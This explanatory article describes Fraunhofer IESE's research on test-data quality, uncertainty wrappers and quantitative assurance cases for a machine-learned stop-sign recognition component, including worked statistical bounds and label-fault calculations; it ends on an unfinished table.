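# Fraunhofer IESE's research on data quality and data requirements for safe machine learning

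## What Fraunhofer IESE studies and the terms it uses

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) is a research institute in Kaiserslautern, Germany, that develops methods for building software and systems. Some of its researchers study what the data used to train and test a machine-learned component must be like before anyone can argue that the component is safe. Most of their published work concerns test data, the examples developers use to evaluate a finished model. The work does not provide a full theory of training data, the examples from which the model learns.

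Fraunhofer IESE's chronicle lists "Safe AI" as the motto of 2018 and "Dependable AI" as one of four focus topics for 2020. The central authors are Michael Kläs, the institute's "Expert for Safe AI", and Lisa Jöckel of its Data Science department. Their regular co-authors include Rasmus Adler, Jan Reich, Pascal Gerber and Janek Groß, who has since moved to Hochschule Mainz. Some papers also have co-authors from outside the institute. For example, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) wrote *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* with researchers from the University of York and the German company TRUMPF. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research partly funded the work on test data through the DAITA (Dependable AI Test dAta) project. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the project identified core quality characteristics of test data and developed a framework for evaluating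 and improving such data.

### Examples in place of a specification

In conventional software, engineers specify what a component should do, and testers compare its behaviour with the specification. IEEE 610, a standard engineering glossary, requires a specification to be complete, precise and verifiable. However, Kläs (2018) explains in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that people can specify the expected behaviour of a learned component only in part, because an algorithm generalises the component's behaviour from a data sample. For example, no list could describe every image that shows a stop sign, so developers collect images and label each with the correct answer. These labelled images are the closest thing to a definition of the task. Inspecting the finished model helps little, because its internal structure rarely follows human intuition.

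The main test of such a component is therefore statistical. Requirements on its correctness are expressed as probabilities. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a component that must detect stop signs correctly in 91% of cases. Developers can measure accuracy only on a sample, so they may also require a level of confidence, such as 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%. The confidence level is how often the statistical procedure used to calculate such a bound gives a correct one.

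Developers often skip this step. In a March 2025 talk, *Towards Reliable AI / ML Testing by Systematic Assessment of Test Data Quality*, Groß, Jöckel and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual way of comparing models, which is to compute each model's score on a dataset. The score is purely descriptive and gives no measure of confidence. They argued that testing an AI model resembles a statistical test, and that the preconditions of such tests are often not met. If the test images differ from what cameras record on the road, or if many labels are wrong, even a very high score on a very large dataset is little evidence of safety.

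Software engineers and data scientists also use different words for testing, which makes it harder for either side to borrow from the other. The 2021 terminology paper by Jöckel and colleagues maps the two vocabularies onto each other. The mapping rests on the authors' own experience in the two fields; they did not survey practitioners. Its main entries, for models that learn from labelled examples, are these:

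| Term in software testing | Conventional component | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Test object | Program code or another executable artefact | The trained model; conventional tests cover the data processing before and after it |
| Test case | Input values, execution conditions and expected result | One labelled data point, such as an image and its sign type |
| Test coverage | Share of the selected test requirements that the test cases address | Seldom explicit; testing usually stops when the dataset runs out |
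| Test script | Scripts derived from the individual test cases | One script that runs the model on the whole dataset |
| Test report | Failed cases and the coverage reached | An aggregate figure such as accuracy, usually without the failed cases |

The two fields differ most in what happens after a failure. A programmer can trace a failed test to a fault in the code and repair it, but a learned model has no equivalent fault, since no single line made it miss the sign. If the aggregate figure falls short of the requirement, the developers have to build a new model. They also need a new test dataset, because they could otherwise use their knowledge of the old test images when building the new model. Good test data is therefore partly used up by testing, which adds to its cost. If the only problem is that the figure is too uncertain, collecting more test cases is enough.

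### The stop-sign component and its scope

Much of the group's safety argument uses a simplified example, which Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. In the example, a vehicle has to stop at every intersection with a stop sign, and a traffic sign recognition component decides from a camera image whether there is a stop sign.

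A data-driven model is a model whose behaviour an algorithm has learned from data, such as a neural network. The data-driven component is the software part that contains this model and any checks around it. A safety-related failure is a wrong outcome of the kind that can lead to harm, such as when the model overlooks a stop sign. Reporting a stop sign where none stands is also an error, but it does not count as a safety-related failure because it does not send the vehicle across an intersection without stopping. When the model misses a sign, the component can still meet its safety requirement if one of the checks marks the outcome as possibly wrong, because the rest of the vehicle can then respond, for instance by reducing speed.

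A model's target application scope (TAS) is the conditions for which developers intend it, such as "public streets in Germany". Kläs and colleagues treat the term as a synonym for operational design domain (ODD), the usual term in the car industry, though the 2021 terminology paper calls the two merely related. In 2018, Kläs defined an application scope more strictly, as a statistical population with limits in time, space and subject matter. The example was all valid traffic signs standing in Germany as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. These limits matter because a test on a sample supports conclusions only about the population that the sample represents. "Public streets in Germany" doesn't specify whether the scope includes snow, night driving or next year's signs, and a developer has to settle this before asking whether a dataset matches the scope.

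### Three sources of uncertainty

Even a carefully tested model will sometimes be wrong. In 2018, Kläs and A. M. Vollmer sorted the reasons into three classes, drawn as the layers of an onion, with model fit at the core, then input quality, then scope compliance.

Model fit covers errors caused by the limits of the learned model itself. For example, a model may misclassify a stop sign in a sharp image taken in full daylight, perhaps because the training data held too few signs seen from that angle. Kläs divides this error into bias, variance and irreducible error. Bias arises when the model is too simple for the task, and variance when its behaviour depends too heavily on the particular training sample. Irreducible error occurs whatever the model. More training data can reduce variance. A more complex model can reduce bias but increases variance, so developers look for a balance. Ordinary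 testing measures the error that remains.

Rain or fog in front of the same sign adds uncertainty from input quality. A model that is very accurate on average may still be unreliable on this one image. Kläs defines this uncertainty as the uncertainty observed in a test situation minus the part that model fit explains. The model itself is poorly placed to estimate it. Knowing that an image has low resolution helps to predict a mistake but not to recognise the sign, so many learning techniques discard such information during training. Kläs therefore mentions that the outcome and its uncertainty could be modelled separately. IESE later took this approach with its uncertainty wrapper, a software layer around an existing model.

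Scope compliance concerns whether a model is being used within its target application scope. A component built for German traffic signs leaves that scope when the vehicle crosses into France, or when someone installs the component in a car in the United States. A model can also leave its scope as conditions change over time. Kläs counts more than 40 traffic signs that Germany introduced, changed or deprecated in 2017 alone. Because a test dataset contains only past data, this kind of change, which statisticians call concept drift, will eventually put almost any model in practical use outside its scope. The error rate measured in testing then no longer carries a statistical guarantee.

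The classification is useful because the classes call for different remedies. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs assess model fit by testing with suitable performance metrics. They assess input quality and scope compliance during use, with a separate model for each that evaluates the current situation. A position check, for example, can detect the border crossing but not a dirty lens. The boundaries between the classes depend on how developers have written the scope. A snow-covered stop sign is an input quality problem if the scope includes winter driving and a scope compliance problem if it doesn't.

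The classification has since entered a German standards document, DIN SPEC 92005, which deals with quantifying uncertainty in machine learning and has been public since January 2024. According to the article *DIN SPEC 92005* on Fraunhofer IESE's blog, the specification contains "a practical classification of sources of uncertainty", for which the article refers to the 2018 paper. Kläs was deputy chairman of the effort, so the adoption is weak evidence of independent support.

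### Input quality and dataset quality

The early papers used "data quality" for the layer that covers rain, fog and dirty lenses. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs called it "input quality" in 2022, as did Groß, Kläs, Jöckel and Gerber in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). Fraunhofer IESE's service page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still uses "data quality" to mean deficiencies in the input to a model.

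Input quality concerns a single input while the model is in use. Dataset quality is how well a whole training, validation or test dataset meets the requirements set for it. In a November 2023 flyer, Fraunhofer IESE lists dataset defects such as outliers that mislead a model during training and wrong labels that teach it incorrect patterns. The institute adds that developers often react to poor data by filtering it out during development, but that this becomes almost impossible once the model is in use.

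Low-quality inputs can raise the quality of a dataset. An image of a stop sign in heavy rain has low input quality, but a test dataset for a component that will have to drive in the rain is worse without such images, because the measured error rate will be too low. The institute therefore also builds tools that add realistic defects to clean data, such as darkness, a steamed-up lens or dirt on a traffic sign.

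### Assurance cases with two branches

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It is usually organized as a tree. The root is the main claim, here that the stop-sign component is sufficiently safe on public streets in Germany. Safety engineers break this claim into smaller ones, stating the strategy and assumptions behind each step, until every remaining claim is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. One might be that the developers have found and corrected wrong labels in the test data, with the record of the search as evidence. An outside assessor can then challenge any individual step.

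The format suited a field without settled rules. In 2022, Kläs and colleagues noted that standards for AI-enabled systems were missing, and that the drafters of new ones, including the road-vehicle document ISO/PAS 8800, were considering assurance cases. But a tree alone does not determine how much safety is enough. In 2021, Kläs, Jöckel and their co-authors proposed splitting the argument near the top into two branches, each with its own criterion for acceptable risk. The slides for *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) show the resulting tree.

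In one branch, developers argue that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires them to keep reducing risk until further effort would be disproportionate. In the other, they argue that the component meets a numerical target, such as keeping the probability of a missed stop sign without a warning below 0.002.

Neither argument can replace the other. A team may do everything practicable and still produce a component that misses too many stop signs, because the technology is not yet good enough for the task. Conversely, a team may meet a lenient target without doing everything practicable. Kläs and colleagues imagine a function that warns of a very small risk people have so far accepted. Even a warning that often fails to appear would be better than none, so the target could be low. Without the ALARP branch, the developers could meet it and leave easy improvements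 undone.

Existing safety standards set no numerical targets for software, because software fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same state always produces the same output. This is also true of a learned model, but Kläs and colleagues argue for a target because faults almost certainly remain in such a model and good techniques exist for estimating how often they will take effect. Engineers can start from the tolerable failure rate or failure probability that the standard IEC 61508 gives for a whole safety function, and work out the component's share with established methods such as fault tree analysis. Alternatively, they can start from a positive risk balance, the requirement that an automated vehicle cause less harm on average than human drivers do. Kläs and colleagues assume that a target for the whole function exists and do not derive one.

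The two branches draw on different phases of development. Specification serves both because it defines the task, the target application scope and the safety target. Construction and analysis support only the ALARP branch. Developers train the model during construction, then look for weak points during analysis and feed the findings back into construction. They can remove faults in these two phases, but they gain no sound estimate of how often the remaining faults will cause a failure. Fixed thresholds for individual measures are also hard to justify in these phases, and the 2021 proposal is to monitor the improvement from each measure and stop when it levels off.

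Testing supports only the numerical branch, because it is meant to measure the finished model, not improve it. Operation again supports both branches. Data from daily use can help improve the next version, which belongs to the ALARP branch. For the numerical branch, monitoring has to confirm that the vehicle is still within the scope for which the test result holds.

The proposal gives the training, analysis and test datasets separate lifecycles. Flawed training data may produce a poor model, which a sound test can still expose, but flawed test data distorts the measurement on which the numerical branch depends. Jöckel and colleagues therefore require that developers keep the test data out of model development, and that it repres、the intended scope and link each input to the correct outcome.

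## What a dataset must satisfy and how IESE checks it

In the numerical branch of the assurance case, a tester runs the model on n images of stop signs, counts the misses, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper bound on the true probability p of a miss. If the model misses none, the bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. The calculation is valid only if the images are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is a separate random draw from the same distribution as the images the model will process in use.

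Three requirements for test data follow from this assumption, as Jöckel and colleagues explained in 2023. The data must be unseen, meaning that nobody used them to develop the model. The inputs must be representative of the target application scope, and the data must link each input to the correct outcome. Kläs and colleagues had already given formulas for representativeness and correct labelling in 2022. Representativeness means

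P(input | dataset) ~ P(input | TAS),

and correct labelling means

P(outcome | input, dataset) ~ P(outcome | input, TAS),

where ~ means that the two distributions match. Multiplying the two left-hand terms gives the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the dataset, and multiplying the right-hand terms gives the one in use. Together the formulas therefore express "identically distributed". Kläs and colleagues state the demand for unseen data in words, and it serves independence.

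### Unseen data

If developers have trained or tuned a model on the test images, a high score may mean only that the model has memorised them. In their March 2025 talk, Groß and colleagues set a stricter rule they call self-containment, under which no data point may allow conclusions about another data point in the training or test dataset.

A team can break this rule even if no image appears in both the training and the test data. A car approaching a stop sign records a series of almost identical frames. If the team splits the frames at random, neighbouring frames end up in both datasets, and the model is tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on. A time-aware split prevents this by keeping each series in one dataset.

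Repeated frames also make a test dataset look larger than it is. Suppose 100,000 test images show only 3,333 signs, with 30 frames of each, and the model gets either all frames of a sign right or all of them wrong. If it makes no errors, treating the images as 100,000 independent cases gives an upper bound of 0.003% on its error rate. The correct bound is 0.09%, because there are only 3,333 independent cases.

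Groß and colleagues also connect self-containment with pre-registered hypotheses, which means stating a claim before looking at the data. A team that tests twenty versions of a model and reports the best score has used the test data to choose a model, so the score is probably too high.

### Representative inputs

The mix of inputs in a test dataset can greatly affect the measured accuracy. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With the ratio of about four cats to three dogs that Wiesbrock gives for Germany, the accuracy in use would be 90.7%. Both testers used unseen, correctly labelled images, but their figures are wrong because their mix of cats and dogs differs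 from the mix in use.

A team may collect road images under conditions that differ from those in the target application scope, for example mostly on dry summer days. Jöckel and Kläs (2019) observed in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* that most datasets are artificially clean, with too few of the defects that occur in real use.

Groß and colleagues list random, stratified and cluster sampling as remedies. In stratified sampling, a team divides the scope into groups, such as types of weather, and draws images from each. In cluster sampling, it draws whole groups, such as complete journeys. This is often cheaper, but images from one journey resemble each other, so the samples are less independent. They also list detecting outliers and extreme values. This requires care because an odd image may be a corrupted file or a real snowstorm, and deleting the snowstorm would make the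 dataset less representative.

### Correct labels

People label most data by hand, and the correct label isn't always clear. In 2021, Jöckel and colleagues gave the example of deciding whether a cancer therapy has succeeded, which requires observing a complex process. A wrong label can make a correct model look worse, but it can also hide a failure. If a labeller overlooks a stop sign and the model overlooks it too, the test counts the outcome as correct.

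Kläs and colleagues point out that images that are hard to label are usually also the ones the model is more likely to get wrong, so labelling errors do not simply cancel out. The remedies in the 2025 talk include systematic labelling, software tools, several labellers or rounds of labelling, and an analysis of how reliable the labels are. Agreement between labellers is useful evidence, but they can agree on a wrong label, for example when they both miss a snow-covered sign.

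### The lifecycle of a dataset

In 2023, Jöckel and colleagues described how these measures fit into the lifecycle of a dataset. The five phases of this lifecycle have the same names as those of the component's lifecycle, but they concern only the data.

During specification, the team sets the requirements for the data. For the stop-sign component, it might require images from all German states, seasons and times of day, in proportion to how much people drive in each. During construction, the team collects and prepares the data, which includes sampling and labelling. During analysis, it looks for weak points and repairs them, for instance by correcting labels. During testing, it estimates how many weak points remain so that it can account for them when it reports the model's test result. Operation is the use of the dataset to train, validate or test a model.

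Analysis and testing require different samples. To correct labels, a team should look first at suspicious images, where errors are most likely. The share of errors among those images can't be used to estimate the share in the whole dataset. For that estimate, the team can have several people relabel a random sample and compare their answers, which Kläs and colleagues consider a reasonable effort.

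They also explain why the estimate is necessary. Based on their experience and their discussions with practitioners, making data defects negligible would take far more than is reasonably practicable in most real projects. The numerical argument therefore has to include the defects that remain, even after a team has done everything reasonably practicable (ALARP) to improve the data.

### Representativeness and coverage

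A representative dataset may contain very few examples of a rare but dangerous condition. If one image in 10,000 shows a stop sign half buried in snow, a representative test dataset of 100,000 images contains about 10 such images. Even if the model gets all 10 right, its failure rate in this condition could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. To lower that bound to 1%, the tester would need 299 such images without a failure, which would require a representative dataset of about 3 million images.

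If the model missed every half-buried sign, its overall miss rate would rise by at most 0.0001, one twentieth of the 0.002 target in the stop-sign example. A model can therefore meet its overall target while failing completely in a rare condition.

Collecting extra images of the rare condition improves coverage but makes the dataset less representative. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 images show half-buried signs, and the model misses half of these and 0.1% of the rest. The measured miss rate is about 0.6%, while the rate in use would be about 0.1%. The team can correct the measured rate by weighting each group of images by its frequency in use, but only if it knows those frequencies.

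IESE's three requirements don't include coverage, but the 2021 terminology paper describes how testers could define it by listing factors such as rain or a dirty lens and requiring test images for their combinations. Jöckel and colleagues add that this takes expert knowledge and that unforeseen situations make any list incomplete. Wiesbrock requires test data to be both complete and representative.

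### Modelling the scope

Both properties depend on a more precise description of the scope than "public streets in Germany". Two 2026 proposals from outside IESE offer ways to produce one, using the term ODD for the scope.

Wiesbrock, who works at the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD and their properties and relations. In the main example, an automatic train, the ontology includes track curves, signals and weather. Wiesbrock divides continuous properties into ranges, such as short and long distances to a signal. Each combination of ranges is an abstract test case, and the model assigns it a probability. A tester then draws test cases according to these probabilities.

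The number of combinations grows quickly. A Bayesian network, the usual tool for such problems, needs a table of conditional probabilities for every property that depends on others. Wiesbrock asks the modeller only for the overall distribution of each property and a function describing each dependency, for example that summers are warmer than winters. Algorithms then compute the full network. Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing the classes until the failure rate is about the same for all situations within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none.

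At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded data. They place a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded condition xᵢ, with a value of 1 at that condition and lower values further away. They then combine the functions:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

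If two of the functions each have a value of 0.5 for a new condition and the others are zero, the combined value is 0.75. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its combined value reaches a threshold, which the researchers calibrate on separate data. If a condition known to lie outside the ODD gets too high a value, the method narrows the functions that contribute most to that value. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and on a case from aviation.

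The DLR method merges near-duplicate records and derives a boundary that does not reflect how often each condition occurs. The boundary can help with checking scope compliance and coverage, but it cannot show that a test dataset is representative. The reasoning can also become circular. If nobody recorded any snow, snow will probably fall outside the derived ODD, and the same recordings will appear to cover the ODD well. Comparing the recordings with a scope that experts wrote down in advance would reveal the gap.

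### Adding realistic defects to images

In 2019, IESE built a smaller probabilistic model of the scope to add rare defects to existing images. Altering real data in a way that leaves the correct label known is called augmentation. Jöckel and Kläs arrange factors such as time, location, weather and vehicle speed in a graph whose arrows show which factors influence others. They take the probabilities from sources such as historical weather data and road maps, and from expert estimates where there are no data. To augment an image, a developer randomly draws a time, a location and the weather there, and uses them to determine which defects to add and how strong to make them. The aim is a dataset in which rain, darkness and dirt occur together as often as they do on the road.

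Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, in *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, implemented seven defects: rain, darkness, backlight, motion blur, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens and steam on the lens. They applied them to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public set of sign photographs. For most defects, an opacity layer determines how strongly each pixel changes and a colour layer determines what it changes to:

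new pixel = opacity × colour + (1 − opacity) × old pixel.

Rain intensity determines the number, length and thickness of the streaks, and the wind and driving direction determine their slant. The program generates new streaks and dirt patterns for every image, because a model could otherwise learn to recognise a fixed pattern.

The defects also affect each other. At night, headlights make a traffic sign much brighter than its background because the sign has a reflective coating. Dirt reduces the reflection, so the program brightens dirty parts of a sign less. Steam on a lens normally makes an image lighter, but less so in the dark. To get these effects right, the program adds defects of the sign first, then of the surroundings, and finally of the camera.

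Image generators might save some of this work. Jöckel and Seifert (2024), in *Data augmentation with Generative AI*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to reproduce the defects. Rain and haze looked acceptable, and the model varied the slant of the rain with the wind. But it darkened the sign along with the background, and when it tried to add dirt or steam, the image did not visibly change. When they asked for darkness, dirt and steam together, it replaced the background with a grey gradient. Newer generators may do better, but developers would still have less control than with conventional image processing.

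A test on augmented images is evidence about real driving only if the model reacts to simulated defects as it does to real ones. IESE's papers do not establish that it does. In 2019, Jöckel and Kläs had yet to determine which augmentation setting corresponds to, say, 4 mm of rainfall, or to compare how artificial and natural defects affect a model. Two years later, according to the terminology paper, it was still unclear how far results on such data carry over to real inputs. A realistic appearance is weak evidence that they do, because a neural network may react to details that people do not notice. The simulated defects must also occur as often as they do in real driving, or the dataset will be unrepresentative even if each image is realistic.

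### The badgers library

For other kinds of data, IESE offers badgers, an open-source Python library. Siebert, Seifert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Badgers* that there were many tools for finding and repairing data defects but hardly any for producing them. Each generator in the library takes a dataset with its labels and returns a damaged version.

In July 2023, most generators were for tables. They could shift values to imitate drift, add random noise, create outliers or change the proportions of the classes. For example, a developer could turn a dataset with four equally common classes into one in which they made up 50%, 25%, 20% and 5%. One outlier generator created points whose values all lay more than three standard deviations from the mean. Other generators were for time series, and one was for text, swapping letters so that "jumps" became "jupms". Support for images was planned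 but not yet available, and Siebert and colleagues described the library as at an early stage.

Badgers is mainly suited to robustness tests, in which a developer chooses a type of defect, increases its strength step by step and observes when the model starts to fail. Unlike the traffic sign framework, the library does not model how often such defects occur in use, so its output is not automatically representative.

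### Searching for wrong labels

Groß's talk, scheduled for 13 March 2025 at HWR Berlin's *Workshop zum Thema der KI-Sicherheit*, includes a trial on real medical data. The dataset came from New Mexico's public health department and covered 38,537 patients and 18 respiratory diseases from 2019 to 2021. Groß and colleagues wanted to find wrong labels and estimate how many remained.

Groß and colleagues used confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021. A classifier, in this case a decision tree trained on 70% of the data, first estimates the probability of every class for each data point. The method then calculates the classifier's typical confidence in each class. If a patient's label is influenza but the classifier's confidence in pneumonia is at least as high as it typically is for pneumonia patients, the label is suspect, and a person can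 check it.

To measure how well the search worked, the researchers planted 98 wrong labels, and the method found 79 of them (81%). Because they planted so few, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 72% to 87%. The method found no wrong labels in the original data.

This does not show that the original labels were correct, because planted faults may be much easier to find than natural ones. A label replaced at random will often clash with the patient's other data. A doctor is more likely to confuse diseases with similar symptoms, which the classifier may also confuse. If a clinic makes the same mistake consistently, the classifier can learn it as the correct pattern. If the method detected only 5% of natural faults, it would have about an 8% chance of finding none when there were 50. Relabelling a random sample would provide better evidence, as long as the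 people doing it have enough information to recognise the disease.

Groß and colleagues also examined how well the data represented different age groups among patients with the most common diseases. They looked for the best compromise between the amount and the variety of test data, and produced a guide for collecting more. They do not appear to have published a full paper on the trial, and they do not explain in the slides how they chose the planted faults. The trial therefore demonstrates the method but provides little evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

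### Turning checks into evidence with pyAC

A check helps a safety argument only if an assessor can see what the team did and why it matters. Safety engineers have specialized software for assurance cases, but data scientists rarely know it. In 2023, Jöckel and colleagues therefore presented pyAC, a framework based on Python and Jupyter Notebook. Jupyter Notebook combines text, code and results in one document.

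The framework's main building blocks are claims, measures and blueprints. Claims work as they do in any other assurance case. A measure is a general way to support a claim, such as searching for wrong labels. A blueprint gives step-by-step instructions and code for carrying out the measure, for instance with confident learning. When a data scientist applies a blueprint to a particular dataset, the completed notebook becomes the evidence. It records the model and data versions and a written conclusion on how far the result supports the claim. An assessor can read the notebook or rerun it.

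Teams can write all the claims in another assurance case tool and use pyAC only to produce the evidence. They can instead take one broad claim about the learned component from that tool and break it down in pyAC.

Jöckel and colleagues demonstrated the framework on labels for traffic sign images. They did not report a study of whether it saves data scientists time or improves safety arguments. The framework makes a check easier to repeat and inspect, but people still have to judge whether the check was enough.

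### What IESE offers for training data

The requirements for training data are less developed. In their paper on traffic signs, Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández say that training data should reflect the intended scope and be comprehensive with regard to relevant defects. This second requirement is closer to coverage than to representativeness. A developer may include many extra snow-covered signs so that the model has enough examples to learn from, but the same surplus in a test dataset would distort the result unless the tester corrected for it. Wiesbrock, by contrast, treats the requirements for training and test data as the same.

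Fraunhofer IESE also offers its augmentation methods for training data, so that models can learn to cope with poor inputs. Developers can search training data for wrong labels and outliers too. Like other work during model construction, these measures support only the ALARP branch of the assurance case and provide no numerical guarantee. Any benefit of better training data has to show up when the finished model is tested.

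## How data defects change uncertainty estimates and safety targets

A safety argument uses test data to support two kinds of numerical claim. The first is about a single outcome, such as a claim that there is at most a 0.2% chance that the component has misread the sign ahead. The second is about all outcomes together, such as a claim that the component overlooks fewer than 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. IESE has a method for each kind of claim, and defects in the data can make either percentage too low.

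### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). The wrapper is a software layer around an existing data-driven model. For each input, it gives an upper bound on the probability that the model's outcome is wrong. It works without access to the model's internals and can use information that the model never receives, such as a rain sensor reading.

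Developers begin with quality factors, which are conditions within the target application scope that make errors more likely, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. The wrapper measures each factor with a sensor or a second model trained to recognise it.

A learning algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about these factors, such as whether rainfall exceeds 2 mm per hour. The algorithm chooses the questions that best separate the model's correct outcomes from its wrong ones. Each path through the tree ends in a group of inputs with similar error rates. An expert can read the questions and judge whether they make sense.

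Next, the developers run the model on a calibration dataset, which must represent the scope and exclude the data used to build the tree. They count the errors in each group and calculate a binomial upper bound on the group's error rate at the chosen confidence level.

Finally, the wrapper estimates the probability s that the vehicle is outside the scope, for example from its GPS position, and combines it with the group's bound u. If every outcome outside the scope counts as wrong, the combined bound is

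s + (1 − s)u.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel illustrate the result with a model that reports a speed limit of 50 in three situations. At a confidence level of 99.99%, the uncertainty bound is 0.2% in dry weather in Mannheim and 1.7% in the same place with 7 mm of rain per hour. In New York, it is 100% because tests on German roads cannot support a lower figure there, even though the model may well have read the sign correctly.

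### How much data a low bound needs

If the model makes no errors on the n calibration images in a group, the bound at confidence level CL is

1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n).

A bound of 0.2% at CL = 0.9999 therefore requires about 4,600 error-free images in that group alone. Adding questions to the tree describes the current situation more precisely but leaves fewer images in each group, which raises the bounds. The team can collect extra images of a rare condition without distorting the group's bound, as long as the images are representative of that group.

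Groß, Kläs, Jöckel and Gerber tested an extended uncertainty wrapper in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They added nine kinds of simulated defect to series of photographs from the German traffic sign benchmark. A majority vote over successive images of the same sign reduced the share of wrong outcomes from 7.89% to 5.57%. The wrapper's uncertainty estimate also depended on how far the earlier outcomes agreed with the vote. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72% at a confidence level of 99.9%.

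Repeated images of the same signs weaken this guarantee, as they would in a test dataset, because the binomial calculation treats every image as independent. The calibration images showed only 392 physical signs, each in 28 simulated settings. If each sign counted as one independent case, even a perfect result would support a bound no lower than 1.7%. The true number of independent cases was probably higher because the settings differed. In the same study, multiplying the uncertainties of successive images as if their errors were independent gave a highly overconfident result.

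A medical application has the same weakness. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied the wrapper to models that identify blood cell types. The 2.3 million measurements used for calibration came from only 33 healthy donors, and measurements from one person are hardly independent. The researchers built no scope model in either study because they regarded all their data as within scope, so the two studies provide no evidence about the wrapper's scope check.

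The decision tree also causes abrupt jumps in the uncertainty estimates. A pedestrian 15.1 m away may fall into a different group from one 14.9 m away and get a very different bound. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs tested five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising, but all five alternatives were harder to interpret and slower to run.

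Conformal prediction, a well-known alternative, produces a set of answers, such as "speed limit 50 or 60", that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found the uncertainty wrapper more reliable for judging a single answer, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to the situation.

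### The stop-sign calculation

In 2022, Kläs and colleagues worked out how to combine test results, runtime checks and data quality in the numerical branch of the assurance case. Their target is to keep p_unsafe, the probability of missing a stop sign without a warning, at or below 0.002, at a confidence level of 0.9999.

They begin with a component that never leaves its scope and has perfect test data. Let p_test be the upper bound on the miss rate from testing. Then

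p_unsafe ≤ p_test.

With 100,000 images of stop signs, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149, an observed miss rate below 0.15%. This limit is lower than the 0.2% target because the confidence level is high.

Real vehicles do leave the scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside it, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If p_OOS is the probability of out-of-scope use,

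p_unsafe ≤ p_test(1 − p_OOS) + p_OOS.

With p_OOS = 0.0005, the limit on p_test falls from 0.002 to 0.0015, which allows only about 105 misses in the test of 100,000 images.

Checks during operation can win some of this back. An uncertainty wrapper, for example, can mark an outcome as doubtful when its bound exceeds a threshold. If such a check catches at least a share p_detect of the misses within the scope,

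p_unsafe ≤ p_test(1 − p_OOS − p_detect) + p_OOS.

In the example, the check catches 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the lower bound at the required confidence is only about 30%. The limit on p_test rises to 0.0021.

A GPS check can also catch some out-of-scope use. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of such use happens outside Germany and that the check detects 99% of it. The share of out-of-scope use detected, p_detectOOS, is then 0.495, and

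p_unsafe ≤ p_test(1 − p_OOS − p_detect) + p_OOS(1 − p_detectOOS)

gives a limit of 0.0025. Thanks to the two checks, the model itself may now miss more signs than the target for the component allows.

### Adding label faults

All these limits assume correct labels. If a label is wrong, the test may fail to record a real miss. The true miss rate is the rate of recorded misses plus the rate of unrecorded ones, and a miss can go unrecorded only if the label is wrong. The rate of unrecorded misses therefore cannot exceed the label-fault rate p_label:

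p(miss | TAS) ≤ p(recorded miss | TAS) + p_label.

With p_label = 0.001, the basic test allows fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. Kläs and colleagues also subtract 0.001 from each of the other limits.

That subtraction is too generous once the component has a runtime check. It assumes that the check catches 30% of the unrecorded misses too, but the team can measure the check's performance only on recorded ones. A sign so badly covered in snow that a labeller overlooked it may also escape the check. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a later poster, use a more cautious formula:

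p_unsafe ≤ p_test(1 − p_OOS − p_detect) + p_OOS(1 − p_detectOOS) + p_label(1 − p_OOS).

The table compares the limits on p_test. The last column follows from the poster's formula with the same example values.

| Included in the calculation | Correct labels | 0.1% label faults, original subtraction | 0.1% label faults, poster's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
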